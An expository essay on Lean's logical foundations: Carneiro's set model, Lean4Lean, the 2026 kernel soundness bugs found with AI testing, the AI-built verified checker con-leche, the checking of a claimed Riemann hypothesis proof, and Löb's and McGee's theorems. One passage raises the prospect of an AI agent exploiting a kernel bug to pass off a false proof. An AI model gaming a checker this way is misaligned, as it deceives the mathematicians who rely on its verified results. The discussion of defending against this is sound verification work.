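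Let n be a natural number that one can describe but not compute, and let a chain of nodes stand for n, n − 1, and so on down to 0. Whether a particular node exists is a proposition that the function may be unable to decide. But the chain has a bottom, so its top node is accessible, and Lean allows recursion along the chain. At each node, the function forms a union indexed by the proofs that the next node down exists. If there is such a proof, the union is one more than the value at the next node. If there is none, the union is the empty set, which is 0. The function therefore returns n at the top without deciding whether any node exists.

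A limit ordinal η needs many nodes below it, with values that get arbitrarily close to η. The function must name these nodes without knowing η. It first computes the value at one node and uses it to construct a large enough supply of names. The names come from functions that take members of a smaller set to ordinals approaching η. Selecting one such function for each η would be a form of choice, so Carneiro uses all the functions that a formula can define over V_η. By excluded middle, there are two possibilities:

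- Every limit ordinal above ω has such a function. The recursion can then compute every ordinal, replacement holds for the trees, and they form a model of ZF.
- Some limit ordinal ρ above ω has none. Then every definable function on a member of V_ρ stays below some height less than ρ. This gives replacement in V_ρ, which is therefore a model of ZF.

The strength of such a familiar theory was easy to misjudge because the known results left a gap. The set model gave only an upper bound, and it uses inaccessible cardinals whether or not the theory needs them. The lower bound came from the tree coding, where choice was the only known source of replacement, but that did not rule out an interpretation without it. Recursion on accessibility had been available all along, and Rocq's standard library uses a similar trick to find a number with a testable property from a proof that one exists. Rathjen's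 weaker theory has neither excluded middle nor propositions that allow this kind of recursion.

Carneiro worked on the proof with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The models proposed the recursion and the use of all definable functions, and wrote most of the roughly 2,000 lines of Lean. Several earlier arguments from the collaboration were wrong, and formalisation exposed a gap in one of the written proofs. The finished theorem takes excluded middle as an explicit hypothesis, and Lean reports that it depends on no axioms. Carneiro expects that further universes will also yield inaccessible cardinals without the axiom of choice, but nobody has checked this.

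### What Lean4Lean found

Lean4Lean is Carneiro's project to write a second kernel for Lean, in Lean, and to verify it against a formal definition of the rules. The kernel already works. In a test that Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, reports, it checked all of Mathlib in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original C++ kernel. The theory behind it is less complete, and it differs from Rocq's in several respects:

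| Property | Lean | Rocq, as MetaRocq formalises it |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting an expression of the right type for a variable preserves typing | Proved | Proved |
| Any two types of an expression are equal | Conjecture | False, but every expression has a principal type |
| Two function types are equal only if their parts are | Conjecture | Proved |
| Removing an unused variable does not affect which expressions are equal | Conjecture | Proved |
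| Different ways of simplifying an expression can always be brought together again | False in this form | Proved |
| Simplification always ends | False | Assumed |
| A program can decide whether an expression has a given type | False | Proved, if simplification always ends |

Carneiro's slides show why no program can decide typing in Lean. Suppose that 0 is accessible under the relation >, so that counting upwards from 0 must come to an end. This is false, but Lean's rules also apply under false assumptions. Under this assumption, we can define a function f with f(n) = f(n + 1) if a given program is still running after n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise. Then f(0) simplifies to 0 if and only if the program stops. A checker that could always decide whether f(0) equals 0 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Lean's kernel therefore recognises only some of the equalities that the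 theory allows. It may find that a equals b and b equals c, but not that a equals c. This can make it reject a correct proof, but not accept a wrong one.

Andreas Abel and Coquand found the example of endless simplification in 2020. Propositional extensionality makes all true propositions equal, so one can convert a proof of any true proposition into a proof of any other. Using these conversions, one can write a proof that keeps applying itself to itself. This proof proves something true, unlike the endless expression in Martin-Löf's 1971 theory. It doesn't affect the set model, because the model maps every proof to •, however the proof simplifies.

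Carneiro once believed that some of the conjectures in the table had been proved. Carneiro (2018, *unique typing*) announced an informal proof of unique typing, and the 2019 thesis presented it as a theorem. By July 2024, Carneiro had found a gap in the proof while formalising it. Typing and equality depend on each other in Lean, and the proof handled this by ranking derivations by how often they switch between the two. It assumed that substituting an expression of rank j into one of rank i gives a result whose rank is at most the larger of i and j. In fact the rank can be as high as i + j, so the induction fails. Carneiro still believes that unique typing is true. MetaRocq's methods do not carry over directly, because Rocq can compare expressions without looking at their types, whereas in Lean two expressions may be equal only because both prove the same proposition.

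The error does not undermine the set model, because the thesis also gives a way to prove soundness without unique typing. But the error affects the verification of the kernel, since some of the kernel's shortcuts are correct only if the conjectures hold. Carneiro has verified the main type-checking functions, but not the parts that handle inductive types or add new definitions.

A failed attempt to prove a lemma revealed a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean stores a summary of the variables in each expression in a fixed number of bits. A universe level wrapped in 2²⁴ operations overflowed the summary, and Lean then treated the level as containing no variables. This made it possible to prove that Prop and Type₀ are the same. Lean's developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it.

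The 2019 model also describes an older version of Lean. Lean 4 added nested inductive types to the kernel, along with a rule that any record equals the record rebuilt from its fields, and Carneiro writes that the original soundness proof no longer applies directly. Sebastian Ullrich's doctoral thesis covers some of the changes. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) reports that the soundness proof was still only on paper in 2025. The model has since become the basis for con-leche, the Lean checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent.

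## Lean's kernel bugs of 2026 and a checker proved consistent by AI

Carneiro's set model supports Lean's rules, but users also rely on the kernel, the program that applies them. In the summer of 2026 people began searching the kernel for bugs with the help of AI, and within weeks they had found several ways to make it accept a proof of False. By October AI models had written a new checker for Lean and proved it consistent relative to set theory. Mathematicians used that checker in November on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

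### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

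The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, in which the type being defined occurs inside another type. For example, one can define a tree as a node with a list of trees attached. The kernel first removes the nesting by replacing "list of trees" with an auxiliary type, which it defines together with the type of trees. If a type had a parameter that played no part in what its constructors contain, that parameter vanished when the kernel built the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked that its argument had the right type. The fix added the missing check, and a later change makes the kernel confirm that these arguments behave as parameters should.

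An ordinary user would not have run into this bug. The part of Lean that translates a user's text into the kernel's language also checks the arguments, and it would have rejected the bad one. Avoiding that check requires a metaprogram, which runs inside Lean and sends definitions directly to the kernel. The bug that Hulin had reported a few days earlier also required a metaprogram, but it was less serious. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do worse damage. Users of comparator, the tool that builds a suspect proof in isolation and checks an exported copy, were safe from it. The Collatz bug worked even against comparator, according to the notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026).

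The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The old version checked the arguments that Lean's kernel did not, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug became known. The disproof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted among the arguments that Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that both bugs were found around the same time because models capable of finding them had just become available.

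Lean4Lean, a second Lean kernel written by Carneiro, had the same bug as the official one because he had ported the code for inductive types from there. The proof that Lean4Lean is correct did not yet cover those types. De Moura thinks an attempt to complete the proof would have exposed the bug.

### The other bugs of that summer

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes, which the developers corrected in six changes. All the mistakes required a metaprogram to trigger, and nanoda caught every one.

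The search continued in August. Lean (2026) reports that the September release fixed three soundness problems that "AI adversarial testing" had found. One bug it describes from this period concerned the rule against extracting data from proofs. To apply this rule, the kernel must determine whether an expression is a proof. For certain malformed expressions, the routine that decides this returned "not a proof" instead of rejecting them altogether. Another bug involved a cache where the kernel recorded expressions it had found to be equal.

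Independent checkers caught some of these errors and missed others:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | Did not have it, but an old version accepted the disproof through another bug | Had the same bug |
| Mistakes behind the six corrections | Caught all of them | No result published |
| Proofs mistaken for data | Also accepted the false proof | Unaffected, as far as Lean's developers know |

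The third fault is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker. Nanoda is written in a different language and by a different author, but it failed on the same false proof.

De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the program and not a hole in Lean's theory, so no set model of the rules could have revealed it. No one had caught an AI system using such a bug on its own initiative to pass off a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen AI agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when asked to. The worry was that an agent required to produce a very long proof might someday find it easier to look for a bug.

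### Paulson and de Moura on what a kernel should contain

Five days after Kumar published the disproof, Paulson (2026) drew a different lesson from it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* Paulson had formalised Gödel's proof about the axiom of choice in Isabelle, which, like HOL Light, follows a design by Robin Milner. Such a system need not keep a theorem's proof once the kernel has created the theorem. Lean stores a complete proof term for each theorem, partly so that other programs can check it. Paulson considered this a waste of memory and compared it to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

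Paulson also complains that the kernels of type theories contain too much. Lean's kernel has rules for nested inductive types, and Rocq's has rules for recursive functions. In set theory and higher-order logic, users can construct both from a few axioms. To define a set inductively, one specifies an operation that turns sets into sets and takes the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. To define a recursive function, one proves by induction along a well-founded relation that it exists. The work is tedious, but it takes place outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot make the logic inconsistent. Paulson borrows Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages "of theft over honest toil". Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle to readers who care most about soundness.

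De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later. It does not mention Paulson, but it defends the practice that Paulson had attacked. Some people had proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send a bad definition to the kernel. De Moura replied that an attacker could also write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself, in a separate process. He said proof terms make this separation possible. He also maintained that independent checking had worked, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs.

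Paulson's claim about independent checkers was too strong. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that the six corrections fixed. However, people found those mistakes by searching for bugs, and no false theorem in actual use depended on them. Tassi's discovery of a critical bug in Rocq is another counterexample.

The complaint about large kernels is more persuasive. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, and Rocq's recent bugs have similarly been concentrated in the guard checker. Lean's developers have since begun what they call a renovation of the kernel's logic, meant to make checkers easier to write, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

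Proof terms are most useful when nobody trusts a proof's author. In a system of Milner's kind, people usually check a development by running the author's program, which is why Candle's designers had to prove that no such program could forge a theorem. An exported proof term is only data, so anyone can give it to several checkers without running any of the author's code.

### Checking each proof by translation into set theory

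Breitner was on leave that summer and had time for an experimental project. More checkers would help, but Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false theorem. Lean4Lean was the obvious candidate, but its metatheory was unfinished. Breitner therefore tried to build a checker that would justify every step it took in a simpler logic. This would guarantee each proof the checker accepted, though it would not prove anything about the checker in general.

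On 30 July Breitner explained the plan to Claude. The new checker was to be a modified nanoda that contained a small proof system for set theory, of the kind Milner had designed. Write [e] for the set that interprets a Lean expression e. The checker then had two obligations:

- Whenever it simplified e to e′, or decided that the two were equal, it had to prove [e] = [e′].
- Whenever it found that e had type t, it had to prove [e] ∈ [t].

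Suppose that a checker simplifies 2 + 1 to 3 while comparing two types. Nanoda continues with 3. The new checker must also prove in set theory that the set for 2 + 1 is the set for 3. If a bug made it simplify 2 + 1 to 4, it could not prove the corresponding equation and would stop. A user would therefore have to trust only the small set-theoretic system and the translation of the final statement. Exporting a proof from Lean in ZFC, as Friedman demands, has the same advantage.

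After a few weeks the checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough for practical use. One reason was that the checker had to construct a set-theoretic statement for each step and pass it along, and some of these statements were very large.

The other reason was more fundamental. Simplifying (λx.b)(a) to b with a in place of x is legitimate only if a belongs to the function's domain. In a type theory, one can usually infer this from the whole expression having a type, because every rule that gives a type to an application requires a function and a suitable argument. (In Lean, this inference may also need one of the conjectures that had delayed Lean4Lean, that function types are equal only if their parts are.) Logicians call such reasoning inversion, because it goes from the conclusion of a rule back to its premises.

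That inference does not hold for sets. Even if [(λx.b)(a)] is a member of some set, [a] may not be in the domain of [λx.b]. For example, a model might assign the empty set to every meaningless application, and the empty set is a member of many sets. The checker therefore had to work out the types of the parts and compare them before each simplification of this kind. This was presumably needed only for the set-theoretic proof, not for a correct verdict. Breitner calls such extra work the "certification tax".

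Breitner never announced the checker and published its code only for the record, but later reused its method for handling nested types. The official kernel handles a nested type by building an equivalent type without nesting and copying its rules. Breitner's checker required proofs that the copied rules were correct, so it constructed the nested type explicitly and generated ordinary Lean theorems about it. Breitner extended this method to all of Lean's inductive types and announced it on 17 August as a separate program, lean-inductive-models, which builds each type from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with one object, pairs and the natural numbers.

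This is close to the honest toil that Paulson had recommended. He had wondered why type theories could not derive such constructions from a more basic calculus, and suspected a technical reason. Lean's logic can derive them, but the rules of a constructed type are equations that somebody has proved, whereas the kernel applies the rules of a built-in type automatically whenever it simplifies an expression.

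### The theorem about con-leche

A verified checker doesn't have to repeat the set-theoretic reasoning for each input, because a single proof about the program covers every input. Breitner and Claude next built a checker of this kind, con-leche. In October, de Moura announced it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) as the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent.

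The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a checker has accepted so far. The model follows Carneiro's. An argument for such a theorem can follow the order in which the checker reads its input:

1. The empty environment has a model, since there is nothing to interpret.
2. Suppose that the environment accepted so far has a model, and that con-leche now accepts e as a proof of the statement t. One shows that the program's checks succeed only if [e] ∈ [t].
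3. Let the name of the new theorem stand for the set [e]. The larger environment then has a model too. Definitions work in the same way, and for a new inductive type one has to find a set with the required properties.
4. If con-leche ever accepted a proof of False, the set that interprets this proof would be a member of the set for False, which is empty.

Most of the work is in the second step, which requires facts about the functions that simplify expressions, compare them and find their types. The abandoned checker had to prove these kinds of statement afresh for each input. Breitner indicates that the lack of inversion still caused difficulties after the first attempt.

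The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Carneiro's model uses ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. The proof is itself written in Lean, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it needs some assumption of this kind if con-leche is to check Lean's full logic. Kumar and colleagues added a hypothesis about set theory to their theorems about HOL for the same reason.

The theorem relates the program directly to sets and does not require con-leche to follow Lean's official rules. Con-leche could in principle accept a step that those rules forbid, which would be harmless as long as the step was valid in the model. MetaRocq and Lean4Lean instead define the rules first and then compare a program with them, so they need a well-developed theory of typing. This difference may explain why con-leche was ready first, although work on Lean4Lean began years earlier.

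The theorem also doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every correct proof. The Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers run by Lean's developers, had 97 invalid and 150 valid test proofs in late November. Con-leche accepted none of the invalid ones, but it returned no verdict on three of them and six of the valid ones.

### Claude's part and Breitner's

De Moura writes that Claude, in its Fable and Opus versions, implemented con-leche and proved it consistent "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. Breitner describes con-leche as a checker "that I had just created". The accounts are compatible, since Breitner had chosen to interpret Lean in set theory and had spent weeks finding out, with Claude's help, where that approach ran into trouble, while Claude wrote the program and the proof. Breitner also maintains con-leche, making the same changes as the official kernel and repairing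 the proof.

Claude worked from an existing logic and model. Lean's rules had existed for years, and Carneiro had described their interpretation in sets in 2019. Claude contributed a working program and a formal proof detailed enough for a kernel to check, about two and a half months after Breitner began the first experiment. Most of the earlier verification projects took years, although they also had to develop much of the theory and many of the tools.

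Con-leche, though verified, needs less computation than the official kernel to check Mathlib. De Moura reports that it executed 31% fewer instructions on the whole library and finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Kernel Arena converts instruction counts into a standard processor time, which in late November was 17 minutes for con-leche on Mathlib, 16 for nanoda and 34 for the official kernel. The fastest unverified checker needed about one minute, so con-leche's advantage partly reflects how much room the official kernel had for improvement.

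### con-ron and the runtime

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code. Lean's compiler turns this code into a program that relies on Lean's runtime to manage memory and calculate with large numbers. Neither the compiler nor the runtime has a correctness proof, whereas Candle's guarantee extends to the machine code.

People had found bugs in this layer too. In April, kirancodes's *log who watches the watchers* described using AI to test a verified Lean program for compressing data. The test found a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, a bug in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its marks of approval next to a few lines of nonsense. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, not in the kernel. The company had found the bug while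 using GPT-5.6 to review code. But con-leche is a Lean program, so a mistake in Lean's basic functions could in principle make it behave differently from its source code.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust program, con-ron, carries out con-leche's checking algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that they contain the same bug as Lean's. If both programs accept a proof, a fault in either compiler is therefore unlikely to be the reason. However, con-ron's guarantee comes from con-leche, so con-ron would offer no protection if the consistency theorem were badly worded or its proof were faulty.

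Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes both programs, along with nanoda and Lean4Lean. A single command runs a user's proof through all four and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

### The official kernel checks con-leche's proof

The proof that con-leche is consistent depends on the official kernel, whose bugs were the reason for writing con-leche. An error could still go undetected in three ways.

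A bug in the official kernel could have let through a false step in con-leche's proof. Harrison's answer, that an unknown bug is unlikely to affect exactly this proof, is reasonable if errors are accidental. It is less reassuring when the proof is written by an AI system whose task is to get the kernel to accept it, since other AI systems were finding kernel bugs in the same months. Nobody has reported any sign that the proof relies on such a bug. The best precaution is to check the proof with other kernels, and the Kernel Arena does something like this. One of its tests is an export of con-leche, probably including the consistency proof, and both nanoda and Lean4Lean accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, but this adds little evidence, because an unsound checker might accept a faulty proof of its own soundness.

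A flaw in Lean's logic would be harder to detect. If the logic were inconsistent, one could prove in it that con-leche is consistent, whatever con-leche did, and every correct kernel would accept the proof. Con-leche's theorem is therefore good evidence against a flaw in features that its proof does not use. The evidence against a flaw in the central rules is Carneiro's argument on paper, which people can follow without trusting Lean. Redoing con-leche's proof in Isabelle/ZF or HOL4 would provide a formal check that does not depend on Lean's logic.

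The definitions in the theorem could also be wrong. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but someone still has to read and understand how the formal statement defines "accepts" and "has a model", and how it expresses the assumption about set theory. Lean4Lean would provide a partial cross-check, because its theorem is about a separately written account of Lean's rules. In October de Moura expected Lean4Lean's verification to be complete within a few months. On 3 December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the metatheory, but nobody had published it.

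Adding more unverified checkers helps less than one might expect from their number, because programmers and AI models working from the same description tend to find the same parts difficult. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. In late November, six of them accepted the same invalid proof, which involved nested types. The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and Lean4Lean all rejected it.

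### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof discovered with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that it came with a four-page note and no paper, so at first mathematicians had no written argument to follow and their confidence had to come from the checkers.

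Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the main ones within hours, using Claude Code. The source compiled without errors, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof took up 62 gigabytes and contained about 1.5 million declarations. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave these results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

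| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | Exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean4Lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
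| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Exported proof | Declined |

The two declined because the proof uses a kind of inductive type that those versions did not support. Sutherland distinguishes this from a rejection, since neither program found an error. The newest con-leche supported the type.

The remaining results arrived the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people had accepted the exported proof, and dozens of people had compiled the source and obtained the same export. The tool comparator and a mode of con-leche each confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. The joint statement followed four questions that Xena's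 *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had recommended asking about any AI-generated proof. The first is whether the formal statement means what people say it means.

Claude helped to find this proof, wrote con-leche and carried out Sutherland's checks, so a weakness common to Claude models could have affected all three. But the evidence also includes results from Nanoda and the official kernel, which are older programs by other authors, and from people who compiled the source separately. Using several checkers also helped guard against the string bug that Trail of Bits had found. Alpöge's source compiles with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with that bug, but Nanoda is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions for repeating the con-leche check use Lean 4.36.0.

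The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that the verified checkers also address concerns about flaws in Lean's logic. They do so only to the extent that one accepts con-leche's proof, which is written in the same logic. But the Riemann hypothesis requires less trust in the logic than many other theorems do. Mathematicians have long known that it is equivalent to a statement of the form "every number passes the test P", and if Lean's logic is consistent, any such statement it proves is true. So, given a formal proof of the equivalence, the Riemann hypothesis is true if Lean's logic is consistent and the checkers applied it correctly.

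## Logics that assert their own reliability

A logic that contains arithmetic can express statements about its own derivations by encoding them as numbers, including the statement that everything it proves is true. Adding that statement as an axiom may produce a stronger logic or an inconsistent one, depending on small details of the rules, even though anyone who uses the logic already believes the statement.

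### Löb's theorem

Let S be a system that meets the requirements of Gödel's second theorem, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical sentence stating that S proves A. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that S can prove "if Prov(A), then A" only when S proves A itself. The proof uses the same facts about Prov as Gödel's theorem: S proves Prov(A) whenever it proves A (C1), Prov(if A, then B) and Prov(A) together imply Prov(B) (C2), and Prov(A) implies Prov(Prov(A)) (C3).

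Suppose that S proves "if Prov(A), then A".

1. Gödel's construction yields a sentence L for which S proves "L if and only if (if Prov(L), then A)".
2. So S proves "if L, then (if Prov(L), then A)". Apply C1 to this sentence, and then C2 twice: S proves "if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(A)".
3. By C3, Prov(L) brings Prov(Prov(L)) with it, so S proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(A)".
4. By the supposition, Prov(A) implies A. So S proves "if Prov(L), then A".
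5. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so S proves L.
6. By C1, S proves Prov(L), and step 4 then gives A.

Curry's argument against Church's logic used a sentence X equivalent to "X implies B". L is equivalent to "Prov(L) implies B", and with this one change the argument proves a theorem rather than a contradiction.

Suppose S could prove, for each of its sentences, that the sentence is true if S proves it. Then S could prove "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove this for all its sentences. (The conditional about 0 = 1 amounts to Con(S), so Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's.) The limit also applies to single sentences. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

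A designer can still add such claims as axioms, and there are two ways to do it:

- Add "if S proves A, then A" for every sentence A in the language of S. If all theorems of S are true, the new axioms are true as well, so the enlarged system is consistent. But it vouches only for S and not for itself.
- Add "if this system proves A, then A", where "this system" includes the new axioms. Gödel's construction makes such a definition possible. The enlarged system then proves "if Prov(A), then A" for every A, so by Löb's theorem it proves every A and is inconsistent.

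The two ways differ only in which system one formula describes. Even the first way is safe only if S is sound. For example, the theory ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent if ZFC is. But the claim that all the theory's theorems are true implies that the theory is consistent, and hence that ZFC is, which contradicts the axiom ¬Con(ZFC). Adding the claim therefore exposes a fault that interpreting the theory in ZFC would not.

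Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied the effect of repeating the first step through the infinite ordinals as well as the finite numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, report that the resulting sequences of logics prove every true sentence of arithmetic, though only in "a rather technical sense".

### Three sets of rules for truth

Prov applies to sentences that have a proof, but a designer may prefer to speak of truth directly. The designer can add a new symbol T to PA, where T(A) means that the sentence with A's code number is true. T has no definition, so its behavior depends entirely on the rules that govern it.

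| Rules for T | Verdict | Method |
|---|---|---|
| "T(A) if and only if A", for arithmetical A | Consistent if PA is, with no new theorems of arithmetic | Interpretation in PA |
| The same for every A, including sentences that contain T | Inconsistent | Derivation of a contradiction |
| The Friedman–Sheard rules | Consistent, and right about arithmetic, but ω-inconsistent | Models for the first two, a derivation for the third |

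**Arithmetical sentences only.** Suppose that the first system proves an arithmetical sentence B. The derivation uses the new axioms for only finitely many sentences A₁, ..., Aₙ. Replace T(x) throughout by the formula

"x is the code of A₁, and A₁; or ...; or x is the code of Aₙ, and Aₙ".

Each new axiom in the derivation becomes a theorem of PA, because different sentences have different codes. Induction axioms that contain T become ordinary induction axioms. B does not contain T, so it stays the same, and PA proves it. In particular, a proof of 0 = 1 would become a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. As with other interpretations, even someone who doubts PA can accept the argument.

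The system cannot prove that, for every arithmetical sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true, because the same replacement formula holds of at most n sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) credits Tarski with noticing this weakness. The usual remedy is to add general axioms, such as "for every arithmetical A, not-A is true if and only if A is not true", with similar ones for "and", "or" and the quantifiers. The system still proves nothing new about numbers unless T may appear in the induction axioms. If it may, one can prove by induction on the length of derivations that every theorem of PA is true, and so that PA is consistent.

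Proving the reliability of PA takes very little induction. In 1986 Henryk Kotlarski published a proof that induction for formulas with only bounded quantifiers is enough. Richard Heck and Albert Visser found a gap in the proof around 2012, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mateusz Łełyk finally proved the result in 2023. Even the stronger system establishes only the reliability of PA, not its own.

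Gödel's construction yields a sentence λ, the liar, for which PA proves "λ if and only if not T(λ)". The second set of rules covers all sentences, so it includes "T(λ) if and only if λ". Together they imply the contradiction "T(λ) if and only if not T(λ)".

Vann McGee showed in 1992 that it does not work to keep the schema and drop only the instances that cause trouble. Let B be any arithmetical sentence, and let C be a sentence for which PA proves "C if and only if (T(C) if and only if B)". Moving the brackets in a chain of "if and only if" does not affect its truth, so PA also proves "(T(C) if and only if C) if and only if B". Accepting the schema for C therefore amounts to accepting B. If B is ¬Con(PA), this instance is consistent with PA and would pass a consistency check, but it yields the false theorem that PA is inconsistent.

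In 1987, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published a compromise theory of truth that logicians call FS. Its truth predicate, T, commutes with "not", "and", "or" and the quantifiers for all sentences, including those that contain T. In place of the axiom "T(A) if and only if A", FS has two rules, which allow one to infer T(A) from a theorem A, and A from a theorem T(A).

Replacing the axiom with rules blocks the liar paradox. Because the rules apply only to theorems, one can no longer assume T(λ) and conclude λ. If FS proved λ, it would prove T(λ), and also "not T(λ)" by the equivalence. If it proved not-λ, it would prove T(λ) and hence λ. So if FS is consistent, it proves neither λ nor not-λ.

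### McGee's theorem

A system is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ, it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that φ does not hold of every number. In 1985, before FS appeared, McGee proved that any theory of truth with certain features is ω-inconsistent, and FS has all of these features. The following proof is close to the one in Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017).

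For a sentence γ, let γ₀ be γ, let γ₁ be T(γ), let γ₂ be T(T(γ)), and so on. Let W be the sentence "for every n, T(γₙ)". Gödel's construction lets us choose γ so that PA proves "γ if and only if not W".

1. Assume W. Taking n = 0 gives T(γ).
2. W also gives T(γₙ₊₁) for every n. Since γₙ₊₁ is the sentence T(γₙ), every instance of W is true. T commutes with "for every", so W is true, which is to say T(W).
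3. By the first rule, T applies to the theorem "γ if and only if not W". T commutes with the connectives, so T(γ) holds if and only if T(W) does not. This contradicts steps 1 and 2.
4. FS therefore proves "not W", and hence γ.
5. Applying the first rule again and again, FS proves T(γ₀), T(γ₁), T(γ₂) and so on. Yet "not W" states that for some n, T(γₙ) is false.

Stern showed that this is Löb's theorem in another form. If one may infer "for every n" from infinitely many separate instances, then the property "A is true however many T's one puts in front of it" satisfies conditions C1, C2 and C3. Löb's theorem then applies to this property, but the axiom for "not" implies that the property never holds of 0 = 1.

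### Why the arithmetic of FS is still right

ω-inconsistency sounds fatal to any claim about numbers, and sometimes it is. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is ω-inconsistent and proves a false sentence of arithmetic. In FS, however, the offending formula contains T. Halbach (1994), in *A System of Complete and Consistent Truth*, approximated FS by a sequence of models, all with the ordinary numbers. Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, give a version of the argument.

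The construction begins with any set S₀ of sentences and a structure in which T holds of exactly those sentences. S₁ is the set of sentences true in that structure. Making T hold of exactly the sentences in S₁ gives a new structure, whose true sentences form S₂, and so on. From stage 1 on, T commutes with the connectives and quantifiers, because S₁ and every later set consist of the sentences true in some structure. For example, each of these sets contains exactly one of A and not-A for every sentence A.

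The two rules need more stages. If A is true at stage n for every starting set, then A is also true at stage n + 1, because S₁ could itself have been the starting set. A also belongs to Sₙ₊₁, so T(A) is true at stage n + 1. The second rule follows by the reverse argument. So any theorem whose derivation uses the rules fewer than n times is true at stage n. Every derivation is finite, so every theorem of FS is true at some stage. Since every stage uses the ordinary numbers, FS proves no contradiction and no false sentence of arithmetic.

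No single stage satisfies all of FS. If T holds of every sentence at stage 0, the sentences γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, ... behave like this:

| Stage | The one sentence in the list of which T does not hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | γ |
| 2 | T(γ) |
| 3 | T(T(γ)) |
| 4 | T(T(T(γ))) |

Each sentence in the list goes missing once and then stays in for good, but one sentence is missing at every stage after the first. Each T(γₙ) therefore holds from some stage on, and so does the statement that some γₙ is not true. FS can prove all of these without contradiction because a theorem of FS only has to hold from some stage on.

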